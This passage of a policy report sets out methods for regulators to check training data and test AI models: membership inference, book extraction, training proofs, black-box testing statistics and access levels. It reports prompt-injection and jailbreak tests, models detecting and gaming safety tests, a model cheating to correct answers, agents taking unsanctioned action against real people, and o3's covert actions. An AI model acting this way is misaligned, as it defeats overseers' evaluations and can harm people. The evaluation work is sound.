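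*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested these attacks on a far larger scale than any earlier work. The team, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a collection of web texts, up to 100 million of them, so they knew exactly which texts it had processed. They used 128 reference models for each attack, because doubling that number improved the result by only 0.2%.

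The test's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text that the model never processed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. For models that went through their data once, which is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 with no steady trend by model size. Repetition made detection much easier. When the team halved the data for a model with 44 million parameters and went through it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A famous novel that appears on many websites is therefore probably easier to detect than an obscure one.

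These models were much smaller than today's commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. A regulator also couldn't normally run the test on a closed model. The regulator would need the architecture, the training recipe and similar data to build reference models. It would also need an API that returns probabilities along with answers.

Tests that don't use reference models need less computation, but in controlled comparisons they often barely beat guessing. Several earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for them, but those studies used text from after the model's cut-off date as their examples of unseen text. As Hayes and colleagues explain, newer text differs from older text in other ways, so the tests may have detected the text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it.

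### Why most of the flags can be wrong

A test of whether a model was trained on particular books may rarely flag a book the provider didn't use, yet still be wrong about most of the books it flags if the provider used only a small share of those checked. In a hypothetical case, a regulator checks 10,000 books, of which the provider used 1,000. The test catches 5% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,000, so the provider didn't use 90 of the 140 books it flags.

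| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider used the book | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Provider did not use it | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 140 flags are right, or about 36%. In general, if the provider used a share *b* of the books, and the test catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of correct flags is

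*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the provider had used half of the books, 83% of the flags would be right, although the test would be no better. The regulator doesn't know *b*, since that is part of what it wants to find out. It also learns very little when the test doesn't flag a book. The provider used 9.6% of the 9,860 unflagged books, hardly less than the 10% it used of the whole collection.

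A flag on a single book wouldn't win its author a case, but the total number of flags is more informative. If a regulator tests 10,000 books with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the provider used none of them, the test would flag about 100, give or take 10. A count of 140 is good evidence that the provider used some of the books, though it doesn't show which. This works only if the regulator knows the false-alarm rate precisely, because a rate of 1.4% would produce about 140 flags even if the provider had used none of them.

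Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models, but only when the tester presents several documents together. They combine weak signals from many paragraphs into a judgement about a document or a collection. If each paragraph from the training data shifts the score by a tenth of its normal spread, one paragraph is useless on its own, but the average score of 900 independent paragraphs shifts by three times its own spread (√900 × 0.1 = 3). Paragraphs from the same book aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller.

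A regulator would therefore do better to ask whether a model was trained on a publisher's whole archive than whether it was trained on one article. The regulator also needs a fair comparison, ideally with text of the same kind and age that the provider can't have had, such as unpublished drafts from the same publisher.

### Recovering memorised text

Models sometimes repeat their training data almost word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and later models from Meta had memorised some books about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimates. The memorised works included popular books still in copyright, some of them by J. K. Rowling and J. R. R. Tolkien. The researchers reconstructed a highly memorised book starting from a single passage of the real text, but they stress that heavy memorisation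 doesn't guarantee this for every book.

Researchers have since recovered book text from closed models too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) covers four commercial models and fourteen books. In most cases, the method produced near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, but the output then often diverged from the book. The researchers call this a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised and don't claim that any of the four resists extraction better than the others. Cost limited the number of books, although the main stage typically cost less than $1 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

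A long match with a modern novel is much stronger evidence than a membership score, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. The match doesn't show where the provider got the text. The provider may have had a licence or downloaded a pirated copy, and a match limited to the first chapter could come from the free sample that many bookshops put online. Testers also have to turn off web search, because otherwise the chatbot may copy from a page it has just found.

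If the tester recovers nothing, the provider may still have used the book, because models don't memorise everything they process and an output filter may block long quotations. A provider that adds such a filter after the first complaint removes the evidence without changing the weights, so testers should keep dated records of every request and answer. They can also try both methods on the same book, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it.

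A regulator can answer several of its questions without knowing the training data. It can write new test questions instead of proving that the model has memorised the old ones, and it can test directly for bias and dangerous knowledge. But it will usually need the provider's cooperation for copyright claims and many privacy claims.

### Searching the dataset under supervision

The most direct check is to search the training data. The provider gives examiners a computer on which they can search the data but can't copy it out, and they look for titles, web addresses and distinctive sentences. To check for a book, they should search for several short passages from it, because scanning errors and cleaning software may have altered the text. They should also search for pages that are certainly in the data, such as pages from a version of Common Crawl that the provider admits using. If the tool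 misses those pages, its failure to find a novel isn't evidence that the novel is absent.

The examiners can search only what the provider puts on the computer. The provider may have left out a dataset or deleted the book files after training. It may also have trained on another model's retellings of the books, which a search for the original sentences wouldn't find. Comparing totals can reveal a missing dataset. If the training logs record 15 trillion tokens and the searchable files contain 12 trillion, the provider has to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that it trained on some of the data twice. Invoices, storage records and interviews with staff can provide more evidence.

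Euractiv reported that the AI Office asked about copyright compliance in its first formal requests, but a data protection authority or a court hearing a copyright case is more likely to order a search of this kind.

### Records made during training

By the time a court orders a search, the provider may have had years to delete or alter evidence. This is harder if it had to deposit a record of its data with a regulator during training. The simplest version uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change completely if even a comma in the file changes. The provider hashes each batch of data as it trains and deposits the codes with the regulator, which can't read the data from them. In a later dispute, the provider produces the files and an examiner computes the codes again. Matching codes prove that the files haven't changed since the deposit, but they don't prove that the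 provider trained on those files or that it used no others.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, suggests using an earlier method, proof-of-learning, to check what a model was trained on. The developer hands over an encrypted series of records, one for each checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights. Each record contains the weights, the index of the data that produced them, and the other settings needed to repeat that training step. The verifier starts from the previous checkpoint, trains on the listed data and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the recorded ones.

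Checking every training step means repeating the whole training run, which no regulator could afford for a leading model. Spot checks are cheaper but can miss falsified steps. If a provider falsified 10 of 1,000 steps and the verifier repeated 50 at random, it would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The verifier also needs the weights, which many providers don't want to share.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one of the paper's methods, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which software derives the random choices in training. This makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards that ends in the right weights.

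Another of their methods relies on the fact that models temporarily fit their most recent training data too closely. A checkpoint saved soon after the model processed a document should have an unusually low loss on that document. If the developer lists a document that it never used, the loss should not dip. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack known from research on proof-of-learning. Hayes and colleagues later found that texts from late in training tended to be easier to detect, which is consistent with this approach.

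| Check | What it assumes | What a dishonest provider could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised search | The searchable files are all the training data | A separate or deleted dataset; text rewritten by another model |
| Sealed hashes | The provider sealed the files it really used, when it used them | Any data it never sealed |
| Proof-of-learning | The first checkpoint is honest, and the verifier can repeat steps closely | Data used before the first record, in steps that nobody repeats, or in amounts too small to move the weights noticeably |
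| Proof-of-training-data | The provider fixed the seed before training, and the verifier can use the checkpoints and data | Small amounts of undeclared data that the spot checks miss; the original source of rewritten text |

A regulator still needs licences and purchase records, because none of these checks shows that the provider had a right to the data. The checks also don't show that customers are getting the model whose training the verifier examined. Confirming that requires attestation of the running model.

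Later in 2023, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* described research on verifiable training proofs as being at an early stage. It noted that developers could in theory prove that their data came from licensed sources, but typically made general claims that nobody could verify. OpenAI's summary for Astra, published three years later, still consists of such claims. For example, OpenAI describes its crawler as "designed to respect" websites' opt-outs, but provides no record that a website owner could use to check this.

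Sealed hashes would be the easiest of these records to introduce, because they cost little and reveal neither the data nor the weights. Providers can't make them retroactively, so a regulator or large public buyer that wants them for a provider's next model has to ask before training begins.

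## Testing a model through its interface

A regulator can test a model's behavior without knowing how it was built. An official in Tallinn with an account and a budget can send questions to a US model through its API and grade the answers. This requires only black-box access, meaning access to the model's inputs and outputs. Black-box testing takes less cooperation from the provider than any other way of examining the model itself, so most governments will start with it.

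### Setting up the test

Suppose a health ministry must decide whether hospitals may use a chatbot that runs on a foreign model. "Is it safe?" is too vague to test, so the ministry needs to list what hospitals will use the chatbot for and what could go wrong, such as a wrong dose, a leaked patient record or a failure to send someone with chest pain to hospital. It should also write down what counts as a failure before anyone reads the chatbot's answers, because graders may otherwise adjust the rule to fit the result.

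Scoring rules need care, especially for agents. In July 2025, an international network of government AI institutes tested whether agents would assist fraud or leak sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tests were scored. If the user asked for something malicious, the agent passed only if it refused outright. In other tasks the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent failed these tasks if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless request. Without the second condition, an agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

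The tester then fixes the model version and records the settings, including the system instructions, any tools or web access, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the wording. A version label such as "latest" is not specific enough, because the provider may replace the model behind it. Small choices can change the result. For its mathematics tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. The ministry should test the chatbot with the hospital supplier's settings, and use the plain API if it wants to learn about the underlying model.

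Public test sets are cheap and let the ministry compare its results with other people's, but the model may have learned the answers in training. New questions avoid this problem but cost more to write. Seah and colleagues used both, taking most of their 158 tasks from seven public collections and adding ten new ones on fraud written by the Kenyan team. Some of the public tasks came from tests for chatbots, so the researchers changed "how can I do this" to "do this" and gave the agents simulated tools. The simulated tools made the tests less realistic but prevented accidents. UK AISI, the British institute, has disclosed that its agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

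A test of ordinary behaviour should copy ordinary use, but a test of capability should give the model every chance to succeed. For hard software tasks, CAISI lets the model run commands, look at the results and try again until it has used up a budget. The budget counts tokens with different weights:

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

CAISI set a budget of 1 million weighted tokens for two of its hardest tests. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester should report the score as a minimum for the model's ability.

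### Grading and repeating

The ministry can check some answers against a key, but it needs people or another model to judge the rest. A model is much cheaper, but the ministry has to know how often it is wrong. Seah and colleagues measured this with a discrepancy rate, the number of tasks on which the judge and a human grader disagreed, divided by the number of tasks the human could grade. They used two models as judges, which is sensible because a single judge may share a blind spot with the model under test.

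Testers also have to repeat each test, since a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. UK AISI uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, according to Digital Today. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of 0.3% to 45%, and two in ten with 2.5% to 56%, so these runs don't show that GPT-5.5 is better at this task. The best model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and a gap as large as the one between it and Kimi K3 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two models were equally good.

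For a test with many independent questions, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of four points, so its true score could easily be eight points higher or lower. The ministry shouldn't prefer it to a model that got 76. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by continuing a test only where the result is still too uncertain. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Most readers will need only the margin of error.

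### What a clean result proves

Suppose the chatbot gives no dangerous answer in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million requests |
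|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Running 3,000 trials is a lot of work for a small ministry, and even if none produces a dangerous answer, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such answers is still about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would give a thousand dangerous answers a day. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the judge notices only 80% of dangerous answers, the bound for a clean result rises to 0.125%, or 3 / (0.8*n*) for *n* trials.

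The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. A tester who writes 100 questions and asks each one 30 times has 3,000 answers but has learned about only 100 situations. With *m* answers per question and a correlation ρ between them, the number of trials is worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth about 194, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. It is nearly always better to write more questions than to repeat the same ones.

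The assumption that the trials resemble real use is even more doubtful. Suppose all 3,000 questions were in English, but 5% of patients write in another language in which the chatbot gives a dangerous answer 4% of the time. These patients alone push the overall failure rate to 0.2%, twice the supposed maximum. Patients also ask follow-up questions, leave out symptoms and upload blurred photographs of pill packets. The ministry can make its tests more realistic by drawing questions from anonymised hospital requests and running a small pilot, though people will use the service differently once they are familiar with it.

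Attackers break the assumption on purpose by searching for inputs that make the model fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker will usually do better by learning from each failure. CAISI tests models for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an agent will read. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system develop attacks tailored to each model, and these succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed US models.

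The ministry can therefore truthfully report that the chatbot gave no dangerous answer to 3,000 questions of a stated kind, but this result doesn't justify claiming that the chatbot is safe 99.9% of the time.

### National languages and local law

Model makers test most heavily in English, so a small country can add the most by testing in its own language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published joint exercises by the network of government institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since. The February exercise was devoted to languages and led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

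*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on that exercise, covers two open-weight models and ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes began with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's restrictions. They translated these into the other nine languages by hand or by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model graded the answers, people in each institute graded them again, and the human grade counted if the two differed.

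Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plentiful training text. Results in all languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. The judge model was useful for a first pass, but people had to check subtle cases.

The graders' comments are more useful to a regulator than the averages. In Malay, Cantonese, Telugu and some other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway, so a grader who read only the first sentence would have passed the response. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a direct refusal, which the report attributes to politeness, so a program that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals. Some translated prompts still contained English names, which made them unlike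 what a local user would write.

The results are a weak guide to today's models. The institutes tested two fairly small models, mostly in a single run, with few graders per language. Their agent exercise five months later included a larger closed model and added Hindi. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran that exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes ran both exercises mainly to improve their methods, and a ministry can reuse those methods and much of the material.

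The language of a question can also change what a model says about politics. CAISI (2025) measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, agreed with Communist Party talking points. The score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. A government that tested only in English would have greatly underestimated the model's agreement in Chinese.

Testing a model on local law requires new questions, because no international test set covers Estonian rules on consent to surgery. Lawyers could write a few hundred from real cases, each with the correct answer, the legal source and the date on which the rule applied. Testers should ask each question twice, once with the country named and once without, to find out whether a model doesn't know the rule or knows it but assumes the patient is in, say, California. A line in the system instructions can correct only the wrong assumption. Graders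 should record invented statutes separately from other mistakes, since a hospital clerk is more likely to trust an answer that cites a paragraph number. When the law changes, the lawyers have to update the answers and run the questions again.

### CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI has published more detailed evaluations of foreign models than most governments could produce. It began with DeepSeek in September 2025. Its report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, describes the method in enough detail for a smaller agency to copy parts of it.

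CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, using Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, which made a set-up mistake unlikely. For comparison, it queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs. In the capability tests, these closed models ran without their system-level safeguards, the filters around the model, so that blocked answers would not lower their scores.

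| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair faults in public software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
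| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

The figures are percentages with standard errors. The hacking and software tests still separate the models, but the mathematics test no longer does because they all score close to the maximum. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

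To combine the tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI puts abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. It had scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. GLM-5.2 was close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

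In its safeguard tests, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that lacked the malicious wording. Its training seems to have made it react to how a request is worded. The sample of thirty requests was also small. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused all of them, the 95% upper bound on its compliance rate would have been nearly 10%.

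#### Criticisms of CAISI's work

The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first report and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". It said that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models, and that agents running on it were 12 times as likely as those running on the US models to follow hijackers' instructions. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a "hit piece" and pointed out that it contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data.

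Hartford is right about what the report lacks, and being easy to hijack doesn't show that a model was deliberately sabotaged. But the political language doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI's later findings don't look like propaganda. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven tests, and called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It had also committed to its set of tests before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. UK AISI reached a similar answer with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, and CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2's hacking ability works out at about four months.

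When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the US models with the filters their customers get, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service. The comparison is fair for a company that plans to run the downloaded weights itself, but a government can't use it to judge how safe Z.ai's hosted chatbot is. CAISI says that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results.

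Outsiders also can't repeat some of the work. PortBench is secret, for good reason, and the Kimi K3 assessment compares that model with leading US models without naming them. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) could report only that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the unnamed US models averaged 76.2%. The Kimi K3 assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had given it 21.4% about two weeks before. CAISI doesn't explain the difference, which is small and changes none of the conclusions.

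#### What downloadable weights made easier

With the weights on its own servers, CAISI knew which model it was testing and could run it as often as its budget allowed. Z.ai couldn't see the questions, slow the answers or close the account. UK AISI and CAISI lacked these advantages with Kimi K3, which they tested before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The margin of error was wider than for any other model in the comparison.

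Several organisations can also check one another's work on a downloadable model. CAISI assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its comparison deserves some suspicion. Anyone with enough computers can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests, but only Anthropic can repeat the Claude tests on the same terms.

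### How these tests mislead

The usual sign that testers haven't tried hard enough to draw out an ability is a score that jumps when someone changes the prompt, adds a tool or allows more computing time. Before reporting that a model can't do something, a regulator should try all three and keep the results of each.

Refusals can also hide an ability. One sign is that a model can find and repair a security flaw but appears to fail when asked to exploit it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest set and took under 11 minutes to finish one task that might take an expert 12 hours. Digital Today notes that these results don't carry over directly to the version the public gets. Conversely, a regulator with an ordinary account can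 learn how well the public version refuses, but not what the model could do without its filters.

Test questions may also have been in a model's training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 16 points behind on the unpublished PortBench. Training on the public questions or their answers could explain the difference, though the two tests also involve different kinds of work. Evaluators can check for this more reliably by rewriting the public questions with new names and numbers. If a model's score drops sharply on versions that people find equally hard, the model had probably memorized answers.

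A correct answer can be misleading even if the question is new. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the company Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. A program that checks only the final answer would give such answers full marks, so somebody has to read a sample of the complete test records, especially for surprising successes.

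#### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. Test scenarios are often neater than real situations, with an oddly named company, a secret file in plain view and a temptation in the second message. In June 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab Neo Research had found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise evaluations. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

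A model's ability to recognise tests is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, since a regulator wants to know how the model responds to a patient when it does not detect a test. It matters less for many tests of ability, because a model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same is true of models from any country if they recognise tests.

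The clearest sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its written reasoning, but many providers don't show customers the full reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. A better method is to write each scenario in two versions, one obviously artificial and one based on real hospital messages, and compare the failure rates. If the model fails 1% of the artificial cases and 4% of the realistic ones, the regulator should rely on the 4% figure and suspect that even this is too low. Evaluators can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internals, but they need more than API access to do so.

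#### Limits on the account and a provider that watches

A regulator without the Commission's powers has to accept the limits on an ordinary account. At 60 requests a minute, three million trials would take 35 days. A limit can also distort the result without stopping the test, for example if the provider starts blocking answers halfway through. The tester should put the questions in random order, so that the blocked questions aren't all on one topic, and look for a sudden change in refusals or response times.

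Such a regulator usually can't have logging disabled either, and the provider's staff may fix failures they find in the logs without intending to cheat. To detect this, the regulator can split its questions at random into two halves and send only one. After the next update, it sends both. If the score on the old half has risen by 20 points but the score on the new half is only three points above the original result, the improvement probably won't help patients. The regulator can also send some questions through a hospital's existing account, if the hospital's contract allows it, to check whether the ministry's account gets special treatment.

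### Staff, time and computing

Computing is often the smallest cost of testing. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on UK AISI's newest simulated networks cost about $42. A run of "The Last Ones" may use up to 100 million tokens. At the DeepSeek V4 Pro prices CAISI quotes, that would cost at most $348 if the model wrote every token. In practice it would cost far less, because an agent mostly rereads its earlier work, which is billed at a discount.

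CAISI's assessments don't state how many people worked on them, but their dates suggest how long they took. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 22 days after the model's release. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took a week, with two of the world's best-equipped institutes sharing the work. The joint exercises needed many more people. The report on languages lists 46 contributors and the one on agents lists 70, though few can have worked on them full time.

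Grading takes up much of that time. Two models and 699 prompts produce 1,398 answers in each language, which one person could grade in about 47 hours at two minutes per answer. No ministry will prove a failure rate below one in a million this way, because the grading would take too long. Three million short answers from GPT-5.4 mini would cost roughly $7,000 at the prices CAISI lists, but one person would need about 60 working years to read them. If a judge model read them instead and wrongly flagged 1%, doctors would still need about 1,000 hours to check the 30,000 flagged answers.

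## Access to weights, internal systems and staff

A tester with an ordinary account often can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it, and can't check whether the model has detected a test when its output doesn't show it. Both checks require access that providers don't sell. The European Commission can now demand this access, including to the weights, while most other governments have to negotiate for it.

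### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers before release; saved versions from during training; a version without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; the probability of each token; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' verdicts | Reading and changing the model's internal activity; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
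| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system instructions; the company's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of the filters | Settings used in service; a detailed description of the company's test methods | Breakdown of the datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | The same | More than 20 working days |
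| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where the decision to release depends on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code of Practice | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

AL1 already offers much more than an ordinary account. The researchers class a version of the model without refusal training as black-box access because the evaluator sees only its answers. "Grey-box" might fit better, since no customer can get such a version.

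More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or report one that the model doesn't have (a false positive). At AL1, they can avoid some false negatives by switching off the filters and reading the model's reasoning, but they will probably find only obvious weaknesses. At AL2, fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most the model can do, and token probabilities make the score depend less on chance, which reduces both kinds of error. At AL3, evaluators may find behaviour that no set of questions had revealed. They can also read the company's transcripts to check whether an alarming result came from a badly designed test.

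The Code requires providers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and names the three standards in the last row of the table. Charnock and colleagues matched these standards to the access levels mainly by using companies' public statements about the access they gave evaluators, and they admit that others may read the Code differently. Basing a standard on current practice also lets companies keep the standard low by offering less access. Some companies had offered evaluators less time than AL1 provides. Under the Code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

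In January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so they placed AL3 beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written in May with the auditing institute AVERI, already counts access to a model's internal activity as state of the art for tests of deception. A provider can therefore cite the January paper against an evaluator who cites the May one. Apollo would benefit from the standard it proposes because it tests models for signs of deception, but it makes a good argument for parity. If the company's staff used a method to reach a conclusion about the model, outsiders who check that conclusion need the same method or an equivalent.

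Much of the case for deeper access goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues on the limits of black-box audits. According to Charnock and colleagues, Casper's team argued that sampling answers can't efficiently cover all the inputs a model might receive, and that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possible phrases, and a tester sending a thousand a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. A tester with access to gradients, which measure how small changes in the input or weights would change the output, can use them to guide the search instead of guessing.

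Casper's paper also points out that providers can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights, because evaluators can work through a special interface to the company's servers or at its offices. Casper also co-wrote the taxonomy and GovAI's proposal for embedded evaluation, so a regulator shouldn't count the three papers as independent support for the same argument.

### What each step beyond the API adds

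The simplest request is for a version of the model with reduced safeguards. If this version writes a working exploit that the public version refused to write, the model already had the ability. The difference between the two versions also shows how much the safeguards achieve. The company should explain how it made the reduced-safeguard version, because extra training can change more than refusals and may make the model more or less capable than the public version.

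Access to a model's full reasoning helps explain a failure, since the model may write that it could solve the task but had better not. An evaluator who can also edit the reasoning can measure how much remarks about being tested affect the model's behavior. Apollo Research did this with o3 in a joint project with OpenAI. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated about being evaluated, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A regulator who had measured 13.2% through the API would have reported little more than half the rate found without those passages.

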